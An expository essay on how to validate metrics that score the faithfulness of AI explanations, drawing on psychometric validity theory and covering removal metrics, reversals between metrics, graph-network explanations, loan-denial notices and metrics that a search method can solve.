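# How to validate the criteria used to judge AI explanations, and whether an evaluation framework can assess itself

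## Explanations, metrics and the validation of metrics

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to show people why an AI model produced the output it did. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore devised explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and return an explanation. Two methods can return conflicting explanations of the same output, so researchers have also devised metrics, which score explanations for qualities such as faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

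The metrics also conflict, so anyone who relies on one needs some reason to think that a high faithfulness score indicates a faithful explanation. Looking for such reasons by testing the metric rather than the explanation is called meta-evaluation.

### From the model to the test of the metric

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a small image-recognition network on handwritten digits pasted over random photographs. Given an image x, the network f returns a prediction ŷ, such as "7". Anyone can check the prediction because each image has a label, and the network is right about 98% of the time.

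An explanation method then takes the image, the network and the prediction, and returns an attribution, which gives each pixel a number for its importance to the output. Gradient, one of the simplest methods, gives each pixel the rate at which the network's score for "7" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. People usually view the attribution as a heatmap laid over the image. A metric then takes the attribution, the image and the network, and returns a single number for the attribution's quality. Finally, meta-evaluation assesses the metric.

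Only the first of these steps, the prediction, can be checked against known correct answers. Scoring the attribution in the same way would require a ground truth, here the list of pixels that really led this network to answer "7". The pixels of the digit are not a reliable substitute, because they show where a person would look, while the network may rely on one corner of the stroke or on the absence of a loop. Hedström and colleagues point out that the difficulty remains even in datasets whose makers planted the relevant features, because a model need not use those features. Establishing the ground truth would require complete knowledge of the model, which would leave little need for the explanation.

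Looking at the heatmap does not solve this problem. If it highlights a patch of background, the explanation method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network relies on backgrounds. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable, since a poor method can draw a neat outline around the digit whatever the network does. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty explanation, and find only one in which a viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion. Appearance is evidence of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, but an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both.

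### Scoring an explanation by removing what it marks

Without ground truth, researchers usually test an explanation by experimenting on the model. If certain pixels matter to the output, removing them should change the output. The experiment needs only the model, the input and the explanation, and it takes little enough compute to run on thousands of images.

Two metrics of this kind apply to rationales, explanations that select a subset of the input as the part that mattered. An attribution becomes a rationale if one keeps, say, the tenth of the pixels with the highest numbers. Write s(x) for the model's score, usually a probability, for the class that it predicted from the whole input. Then:

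comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(rationale removed), where higher is better;

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the rationale kept), where lower is better.

Suppose that the network gives "7" a probability of 0.95 on the full image, 0.30 with the rationale removed, and 0.85 with only the rationale kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.10, which are both fairly good. The two metrics should be used together because each misses some problems. For example, if a network can recognize a 7 from either its top bar or its slanting stroke, a rationale consisting of the bar alone has excellent sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness, because the stroke is still enough for the prediction when the bar is removed. A rationale that includes the entire image scores very well on both metrics but explains nothing, so comparisons make sense only between rationales of similar size.

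A deeper problem is that pixels cannot simply be removed, because this kind of network needs a number at every pixel position. Whoever runs the metric has to replace them with something, such as black, the average colour or random values. Hedström and colleagues drew random values between the lowest and highest in their test images. The network then receives a digit on a photograph with specks or patches of static over it. This input is out-of-distribution, meaning that nothing like it appeared in the training data. Training gives no assurance about how the network will respond to it, so the score may fall because the network has lost the evidence it was using or because the unfamiliar input has disrupted its processing.

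These two effects are hard to separate. If static over an arbitrary tenth of the pixels lowers the probability of "7" by 0.40, we cannot simply credit the rationale in the example with the remaining 0.25 of its 0.65, because the two effects need not add up. Sufficiency is more vulnerable to this problem than comprehensiveness, since keeping only the rationale turns nine tenths of the picture into static. The error also does not cancel when we compare explanation methods. One method may mark a compact blob and another a scatter of single pixels, and the resulting pictures are strange in different ways. The error can also run in the opposite direction and make comprehensiveness too low for a correct rationale. If the rationale is exactly the white stroke of the seven and the replacement colour is black, the result is a black seven, which the network may still recognise.

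Each remedy has a drawback. One can fill the gap with content that is likely according to a second model, but the score then depends partly on that model. One can also retrain the network on images with parts missing, so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining.

### Two faithfulness metrics and one method

Hedström and colleagues explained the digit network with three methods, including Gradient, and scored the explanations with two established faithfulness metrics. Both metrics work by replacing pixels.

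Faithfulness Correlation sums the attributions of a random, fixed-size set of pixels, replaces those pixels, and records how far the network's score falls. It repeats this for many random sets, then computes the correlation between the sums and the drops in score. An attribution with a high correlation counts as faithful. Pixel-Flipping replaces pixels in order of their attributed importance, starting with the most important, and plots the network's score along the way. If the attribution is faithful, the curve should drop steeply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

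After allowing for the difference in direction, one metric put Gradient first of the three methods and the other put it last.

One illustration with three methods is little evidence of how often this happens. Two unrelated metrics would disagree this badly about a given method two times in nine. But two metrics of the same quality should agree more than unrelated ones do, and Hedström and colleagues describe conflicting rankings as frequent in the field. The example still shows that the choice of metric can decide which method wins, since a team using one metric would ship Gradient to its users while a team using the other would discard it.

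The two metrics can conflict even when both are implemented correctly. Pixel-Flipping depends only on the order of the pixels, and its later steps take place after most of the image has been replaced with static. Faithfulness Correlation depends on the sizes and signs of the attributions, including those of unimportant pixels, and every draw damages the image to the same extent. An attribution that ranks the right few pixels at the top but has poor values everywhere else could therefore score well on Pixel-Flipping and badly on Faithfulness Correlation. The metrics may measure two different things that are both called faithfulness, or one may measure faithfulness while the other mostly measures something else, and the scores alone cannot show which is true.

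### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have dealt with this sort of problem for about a century, because they also have no known correct values against which to check a test of intelligence or anxiety. They use the term "construct" for an attribute that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Here, the construct is faithfulness and the test is the metric.

Reliability is the consistency of the scores when the thing measured has not changed. Classical test theory writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is random error. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant, give the standard definition of reliability as the share of the variance in the scores that belongs to the true scores:

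ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X).

Faithfulness Correlation chooses its pixel sets and replacement values at random, so two runs on the same explanation give different scores. Averaging several runs reduces this random error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single measurement has reliability ρ, the average of k equivalent measurements has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For example, if one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four runs has a reliability of 0.8.

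Validity is how well evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct for a given use. An unreliable score cannot be very valid, because if chance causes most of the variation in scores, it also causes most of the differences between explanation methods. A score with reliability ρ can have a correlation of at most √ρ with anything unrelated to its random error, so a metric with a reliability of 0.49 can have a correlation of at most 0.7 with faithfulness.

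A reliable metric is not necessarily valid, because the true score, T, is the average a procedure would give over endless repetitions, not the amount of the construct. Any influence that recurs every time becomes part of T, even if it is irrelevant to the construct. For example, a "faithfulness" metric that merely counts the bright pixels in a heatmap is perfectly reliable, since it gives the same number on every run, but that number has no bearing on what the model does. A more realistic case is the network's reaction to static. If static lowers the score in the same way each time, averaging over more runs makes the result steadier but does not reduce the distortion.

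Hedström and colleagues argue that one can study a metric's reliability but not its validity, because a metric scores explanations that nobody can verify, so its scores can't be verified either. This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that validity can only be established by comparison with correct answers. Psychologists gave up that assumption in the 1950s.

### Validation when no criterion is good enough

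The older practice was to validate a test against a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepted as the thing of interest. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks, for example, only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered cases where no such outcome exists. If psychologists validate a test of rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings, the ratings also need validating, and so does every further standard used to check them.

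They proposed instead to spell out what the construct implies and test those implications. A construct gets its meaning from the statements that connect it with other constructs and with things one can observe, a system they called a nomological network. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with the loss of mental efficiency under electric shock (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims. Of the two, only anxiety explains this pattern. Psychologists now speak of convergent validity when measures of the same construct agree, and of discriminant validity when measures of different constructs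 do not. A later design, the multitrait-multimethod table, shows both at once.

The same method applies fairly easily to faithfulness. If a metric measures faithfulness, an explanation computed from a different network should score worse than one computed from the network being explained. Changing the image without changing the network's behaviour should leave the score roughly the same. If someone builds a network that can use only certain features, explanations that name those features should score higher than explanations that do not. Making a heatmap prettier should not change its score. Testing these predictions does not require knowing the true explanation of the digit network's "7". Hedström and colleagues test predictions of this kind when they check that severe damage to the input or the model changes a metric's scores. They classify this check under reliability, but Cronbach and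 Meehl counted a test's response to experimental intervention as evidence about validity.

Such evidence gives a degree of support, seldom a single figure. Cronbach and Meehl show how one might set rough bounds. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variance in the scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then very tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%. The same reasoning could apply to a faithfulness metric whose scores correlated with, say, the number of pixels that an explanation highlights.

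A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one because the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Flawed experiments are a constant worry with removal metrics because of out-of-distribution inputs. The theory is also weak. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show that an instrument can outgrow its first, crude criterion. People first accepted mercury thermometers because they agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch. But that trust was supported by good agreement between observers, regular melting points and, eventually, the kinetic theory of heat, which explained why mercury expands. Research on explanations has nothing comparable yet. In *The Measurement Revolution*, a review of AI-generated measures in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) make the same point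 about their own field, arguing that where theory is weak, a mismatch between measure and theory may count against the theory. They also see the main difficulty in measurement shifting from finding any workable measure to choosing among many plausible ones, which fairly describes research on explanations, with its 41 groups of metrics.

The procedure also requires people who use a construct to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may lead the second to accept a test and the first to reject it. Two researchers who both use the term "faithfulness" can disagree about a metric for the same reason.

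### What validity belongs to

On the view that now prevails in testing, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and to the actions people base on it, so "Is this metric valid?" is not quite a well-formed question. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and forty years later the psychologist Samuel Messick made this central to the theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). A score depends on who took the test and under what conditions, as well as on the test. For explanation metrics, the conditions are the model, the data and the replacement values. Evidence that Pixel-Flipping ranks explanation methods sensibly on a digit network supports using it to rank methods on similar networks. It does not justify a hospital in treating a good score as proof that a particular heatmap of a scan is right.

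Messick also named two general ways a measurement can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of the construct, as when one uses sufficiency without comprehensiveness. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the scores, such as reading ability in a history exam written in difficult prose, or the network's response to static. A metric can have both problems at once, and fixing one does not fix the other.

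Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this as needlessly complicated. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it. They conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how the score relates to other attributes.

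The disagreement matters in practice because correlations can mislead in the way this account predicts. Two removal metrics may agree closely because both react to the same patches of static. Their agreement would look like convergent validity even though faithfulness did not cause it, and one would discover this only by tracing how the explanation produces the score. But such causes cannot be observed directly, so anyone who wants to show that faithfulness drives a score will end up testing predictions, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. It seems best to keep the evidential notion of validity, which comes in degrees and applies to a particular use, and to treat the causal condition as something the evidence must support.

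The other half of the condition, that the attribute exists, is more problematic for explanation metrics. Faithfulness might be a single attribute that explanations have to varying degrees. It might also be a loose name for several attributes: putting the features in the right order, getting their sizes right, including everything the model used, and leaving out everything it did not. If it is several, then on the view of Borsboom and colleagues no metric can be valid for faithfulness as such, and Gradient's first-place and last-place rankings could both be correct.

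## Stating what a metric is supposed to measure

The first step in validating a metric is to write down what the explanation is supposed to show about the model and what result would count against it. A rationale doesn't include this information. When a method marks the top bar of a handwritten 7, one reader may conclude that the network needed the bar, and another that the bar was enough. If the network can also recognize the 7 from the slanting stroke alone, only the second reader is right.

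### Claims that a result can refute

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reviews how researchers had tested explanations of language models for faithfulness, and traces the tests to three assumptions that mostly went unstated. Under the "model assumption", two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method fails if it explains two such models differently. Under the "prediction assumption", a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning on them is similar, so a method fails if its explanation changes when the input and output barely change. Under the "linearity assumption", some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently. The paper treats a heatmap as a claim about which parts mattered more, so a heatmap fails if erasing its top-ranked parts leaves the decision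 unchanged.

Any of these assumptions can be false, and a failed test is then weak evidence against the explanation. Two digit networks could agree on every image even though one relies on the bar and the other on the stroke. A faithful method should explain them differently, and would therefore fail a test based on the model assumption. The linearity assumption is false when one part of the input can substitute for another, as the stroke can for the bar.

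Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must misdescribe the model somewhere, and anyone who searches long enough will find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or regions of the input space. A usable claim of faithfulness should include the inputs it covers and the error it allows.

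### A metric as three choices

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, provide a standard form for such statements. It applies to attributions and rationales for a single output. Let e be the explanation, x the input, and s the model's score for the output that e explains. A metric then consists of a distribution ν of comparisons, each of which pairs x with an altered input x′; an assessment rule ℓ, which records how well the model's scores on x and x′ fit the explanation; and an aggregation rule A, usually the mean, which combines the assessments. Shanklin and colleagues call the three choices together a specification, Σ, and define the "faithfulness functional":

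Faith_Σ(e; x, s) = A_{ω∼ν} [ℓ(ω; s)],

where ω is one comparison drawn from ν and a higher value means a more faithful explanation.

A few conditions keep the parts separate. Whoever generates the comparisons may use the input, the explanation and fixed reference data, but may not use the model's scores to choose them. The assessment may use the model only through s(x) and s(x′). If each assessment is a single number, improving one must never lower the total. The explanation must affect the comparisons or the assessments. A published metric counts as rewritten in this form only if the new version ranks every pair of explanations as the original does.

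The infidelity metric from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) shows how the rewriting works. It treats an attribution φ as a set of predictions. Subtracting a vector I from the features should lower the model's score by φᵀI, the sum of each feature's attribution times its change.

1. For the comparisons, draw I from a chosen distribution μ and set x′ = x − I.
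2. For the assessment, subtract the predicted fall from the actual fall, square the result and reverse its sign: ℓ = −(s(x) − s(x′) − φᵀI)². Squaring penalizes errors in both directions, and the minus sign makes small errors score higher than large ones.
3. For the aggregation, take the mean over all draws.

The result is the negative of infidelity as Yeh and colleagues define it:

INFD(φ) = E_{I∼μ} [(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

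Written this way, the metric makes explicit what counts as evidence against an attribution. A change I drawn from μ counts against the attribution to the extent that the resulting change in the score differs from φᵀI. Changes that μ never produces do not count.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form, and the table lists seven of them. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is closely related to Pixel-Flipping. PGI and PGU are the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features, respectively.

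| Metric | Altered input | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x shifted by a random I | −(actual fall − predicted fall)² | mean |
| Faithfulness Correlation | random feature set of fixed size replaced | fall in score, paired with summed attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | fall in score | one comparison |
| AOPC | top-ranked features replaced, in growing sets | fall in score | mean |
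| PGI | top-ranked features perturbed | size of change, up or down | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | −(fall in score) | one comparison |
| PGU | all other features perturbed | −(size of change, up or down) | mean |

The table shows differences that are not clear from the metrics' names. Comprehensiveness and PGI both test whether the model depends on the marked features, but comprehensiveness rewards only a fall in the score, while PGI rewards a rise equally. If a rationale includes a smudge that made the network less confident in "7", disturbing the smudge raises the score, which improves the rationale's PGI but lowers its comprehensiveness. Choosing between the two metrics therefore requires deciding whether an explanation should include evidence against the prediction.

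### How two metrics reverse a ranking

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, the metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The term doesn't indicate how often such reversals happen on real models.

A model with three features can supply such a case. Write s(ab) for its score when only features a and b are present:

s(abc) = 0.9
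s(ac) = s(bc) = 0.8
s(ab) = s(a) = s(b) = 0.7
s(c) = 0.4

Features a and b are largely redundant. Without c, having both is no better than having one. Feature c is weak alone but adds something to either a or b. We can compare two rationales of the same size, {a} and {c}.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 − s(a) = 0.2 | 0.9 − s(bc) = 0.1 |
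| {c} | 0.9 − s(c) = 0.5 | 0.9 − s(ab) = 0.2 |

Sufficiency favours {a} because a alone produces most of the score. Comprehensiveness favours {c} because b compensates for a when a is missing, but nothing fully compensates for c. The calculation involves no random draws or unfamiliar inputs, so neither result is a mistake.

For the same model, the attribution with the lowest infidelity can change with μ. If μ removes one feature at a time, the score falls by 0.1 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.2 for c. The attribution (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) matches these falls exactly, so its infidelity is zero, and it ranks c first. If μ removes two features at a time, the score falls by 0.5 for a and b together, and by 0.2 for each of the other pairs. The attribution with zero infidelity is now (0.25, 0.25, −0.05), which ranks c last, with a negative value. Each attribution has an infidelity of about 0.036 under the other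 μ. An infidelity score therefore means little unless μ is reported with it.

Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with a four-feature model on which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all reverse one another. Adding a feature never lowers the score of that model or of the three-feature model here, so the reversals do not require an erratic model.

### Error, rival targets or an incomplete requirement

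Measurement error can explain some of these conflicts. The metrics may be imperfect measures of a single quantity, in which case the remedy is better measurement. For example, if two laboratories agree on which altered inputs matter but approximate them with different kinds of static, at least one laboratory's scores contain error. But measurement error cannot explain the conflict over {a} and {c}, where every number is exact.

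Another possibility is that researchers use one name for different targets. One researcher might call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation actually uses the features it names, while another might call it faithful if removing those features lowers the model's score. They would disagree about what kind of fact makes an explanation accurate, so no result from either metric would persuade the other side.

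Shanklin and colleagues instead favour reading the requirement as shared but incomplete. Everyone agrees that the explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but nobody can judge accuracy without a definite claim, and a rationale or an attribution does not specify which claim it makes. {a} is the better answer if the claim is "this feature supports the prediction by itself", and {c} is better if the claim is "the prediction depends on this feature". The choice between these claims has to depend on how someone will use the explanation.

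They also argue from the eight rewritten metrics, which all test an explanation against the model's scores and differ only in the content or scope of the claim. This argument is weaker, because part of the result follows from the conditions placed on the functional. These allow a metric to use the model only through its scores, which excludes any metric that inspects the internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to metrics of the kind they study. Within that group, sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different quantities, whether we speak of rival targets or of an incomplete requirement, so a conflict between them is not evidence against either.

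*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete". Its evidence concerns models with two parts, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers usually accept the highlight as faithful by construction, since the predictor had no other input. But the selector can make the decision itself and encode it in the choice of highlight, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict such models' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove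 the predictors used the positions, but the usual definition of faithfulness does not rule it out.

A selector can also mislead without using a code. Given a long, mixed review of a book holder, it might process the whole text, classify the review as positive, and highlight only the word "nice". The predictor receives only that word, so it will very likely classify the review as positive too. The highlight then accurately shows what the predictor received but poorly explains why the system reached its decision.

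Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must also match the decision process that people naturally infer from it. They list claims that people might attach to a highlight and group the reasonable ones into two kinds of behaviour. The system either summarizes, picking out the important text before deciding, or presents evidence, deciding first and then finding text that supports the decision. A selector trained on the final task cannot guarantee either behaviour. In their alternative, the predictor decides from the full text, and the selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same answer. This guarantees that the highlight is supporting evidence, but not that it contains everything the predictor used.

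Their solution lets the audience's expectations determine what the explanation claims, but these vary between people and may include things no explanation can deliver. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the evaluation depends on what people take the explanation to claim, but they want reasons for attributing one claim to it rather than another. They look for those reasons in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

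### When a strict claim is empty

Writing the claim down can also show that it is not worth testing. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node updates its internal state using messages from its neighbours. An explanation is a part of the graph, and the paper calls it strictly faithful if changing the rest of the graph never affects the output and changing the explanation always does.

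They prove that this standard is useless for injective networks, an important class of these networks. An injective network never gives two different neighbourhoods the same internal state, so it discards no information on the way to its output. If it has L layers and classifies a single node, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within L steps of that node. If it classifies a whole graph, the only such explanation is the whole graph. Both explanations can be written down without looking at what the network has learned.

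Azzolin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not always a sensible design goal, but their proof supports this only for strict faithfulness in injective networks. They note that one can accept less than perfect faithfulness in return for a smaller and more informative explanation, much as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. The result does not extend to modular networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another predicts from it. There, a strictly faithful explanation can be informative. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) later found, in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, that a self-explaining network can be as accurate as possible while its explanations are unrelated to how it infers the labels, and that most faithfulness metrics can miss this. They responded by proposing another faithfulness metric, so they had evidently not given up on faithfulness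 as a goal.

The 2025 paper also gives a good example of a metric that does not fit its claim. People commonly expect an explanation to contain all *and only* the relevant parts. In the example, a one-layer network classifies the first node in a chain, so only the neighbouring node's message can reach that node. One explanation consists of the single edge that carries this message, and another consists of the entire chain. A metric that deletes the whole explanation and records the change in output does not penalise the irrelevant edges. It gives both explanations the same score because the first node loses its only message either way.

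Azzolin and colleagues proposed deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead, so that irrelevant edges lower the chance of deleting a relevant one. When they enlarged one model's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, an established metric that deletes edges at random rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34. Comprehensiveness also fails to penalize explanations for including irrelevant content.

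### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a case where the law requires an explanation. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must give the applicant the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. The duty to give accurate reasons remains, although recent changes have narrowed other parts of this law. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew its guidance on notices for complex algorithms, and a rule that took effect in July 2026 eliminated the test for policies with discriminatory effects, according to the law firm Cooley's bulletin *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

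CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, settles part of the claim. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without "too short". Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may choose among methods for selecting them.

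One such method comes from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. The score s is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the borrower will default. With two factors, where d marks the applicant's values and r the reference values, the contribution of factor 1 is

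E₁ = ½ {[s(d₁, d₂) − s(r₁, d₂)] + [s(d₁, r₂) − s(r₁, r₂)]}.

This is the average of factor 1's effect when factor 2 is at the applicant's value and its effect when factor 2 is at the reference value. With more factors, the method averages over every order of switching them from their reference values to the applicant's values. The notice then lists the factors with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated data. They first grouped closely related variables. For an applicant whose predicted default probability was 0.294, against a limit of 0.25, the method attributed 59% of the difference to a short credit history and 36% to recent credit inquiries.

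Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this selection is equivalent to maximizing a variant of Faithfulness Correlation. Each comparison replaces a random group of the applicant's factors with reference values, and the metric correlates the fall in the score with the share of the notice's factors that the group contains. The random draw is weighted towards very small and very large groups. They use this formulation to examine two choices in the procedure, the reference profile and the treatment of interacting factors.

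The legal setting supports a reference point close to the approval limit fairly well. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it. The first selection method that the CFPB describes compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The notices are also meant to educate consumers. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, consumers would benefit from learning, for instance, that they had changed jobs too recently. That purpose favours showing applicants where they fell short of approval rather than of an excellent record.

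Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their demonstration uses the 75th percentile of each variable, which gives a default probability of 0.016. In log-odds, the applicant is at −0.88, the limit at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. Only about 7% of the difference that the method divides up lies between the applicant and approval. The rest separates a barely acceptable applicant from an excellent one, and the factors that matter over that range may differ from those that decided the case. The setting favours a reference near the limit, but the regulation does not forbid a distant one, and the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants.

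How to treat interactions between factors remains open. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

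Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose the model applies a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor, just as comprehensiveness undervalued a in the three-feature model because b could take its place. The regulation does not define a principal reason precisely enough to decide between the two rankings, and more accurate calculation would not help, since a bank can compute both exactly. Before testing how well any metric identifies principal reasons, the bank has to decide whether a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the responsibility or one whose correction would make a large difference, and defend that decision.

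## Checking whether a metric favours methods built on the same assumption

Once a metric's assumption is explicit, we can check whether any of the competing explanation methods is built on the same one. Suppose a model's score is 3*a* + *b*, and for one input *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The Gradient method scores each feature by the rate at which it changes the model's score, which is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so it ranks *a* first. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. If removal means setting a feature to zero, the score falls by 0.3 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*, so occlusion ranks *b* first. Both attributions are correct about the model, but Pixel-Flipping with zero as the replacement value will favour occlusion, because removing *b* first makes the score drop faster. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*,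 use linear models like this one to argue that a metric can fairly judge only methods whose goal is compatible with its own.

The comparison becomes circular when researchers cite occlusion's high score as evidence that occlusion is the more accurate method. This is an example of what philosophers call epistemic circularity, and here one can often prove its presence.

### A method that cannot lose

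Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, start from the observation that most metrics need only the input x, the explanation e and the model f. An explanation method has access to x and f too, so nothing stops it from searching for the explanation with the highest score. Let m be a metric on which higher is better, and let x have L words. An attribution e* "solves" m if

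m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every e in ℝᴸ.

Their theorem is that occlusion solves two published metrics. One is deletion rank correlation, the rank correlation between the attributions and the changes in score when each word is removed on its own. The other is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision.

Occlusion's attributions are the changes in score when each word is removed, so their rank correlation with those changes is 1, the highest possible value. The word that occlusion ranks first is also the one whose removal lowers the score most, so if removing one word can change the decision, removing this word will.

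The last step holds only when there are two classes. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.50 and two other classes 0.30 and 0.20. Removing one word might change these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while removing another changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Occlusion ranks the first word higher, but only removing the second changes the decision. Zhou and Shah's experiments used two classes, and occlusion came first on both metrics, with a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. That correlation is not evidence of how good occlusion is, since it would have been the same for almost any model.

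### Searching for the highest score

For most metrics, nobody has a formula for the best explanation, but a computer can look for it. Zhou and Shah did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every deletion step instead of computed for one rationale. Write x₋ₗ for the input without its l top-ranked words and x₊ₗ for the input with only those words. Then:

κ = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x₋ₗ)], where higher is better;

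σ = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x₊ₗ)], where lower is better;

Δ = κ − σ,

with both sums running from l = 0 to L. Only the order of the words affects Δ, but their test sentences averaged 19 words, and 19 words have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders. Fortunately, each term depends only on which words have come so far, so an incomplete ordering already has a partial score. This makes a beam search possible:

1. Try each word in first place and compute the partial scores.
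2. Keep the 100 best partial orderings and extend each of them with every remaining word.
3. Repeat until every word has a place, then return the best ordering.

For 19 words, the search examines fewer than 16,000 partial orderings. It can miss the best ordering, because one that starts badly may finish well.

Zhou and Shah ran the search on a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and compared the results with those of established methods. LIME fits a linear model to the language model's outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the coefficients as attributions. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be switched. The Wells Fargo researchers used these values for loan refusals. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

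| Method | Δ (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.006 |

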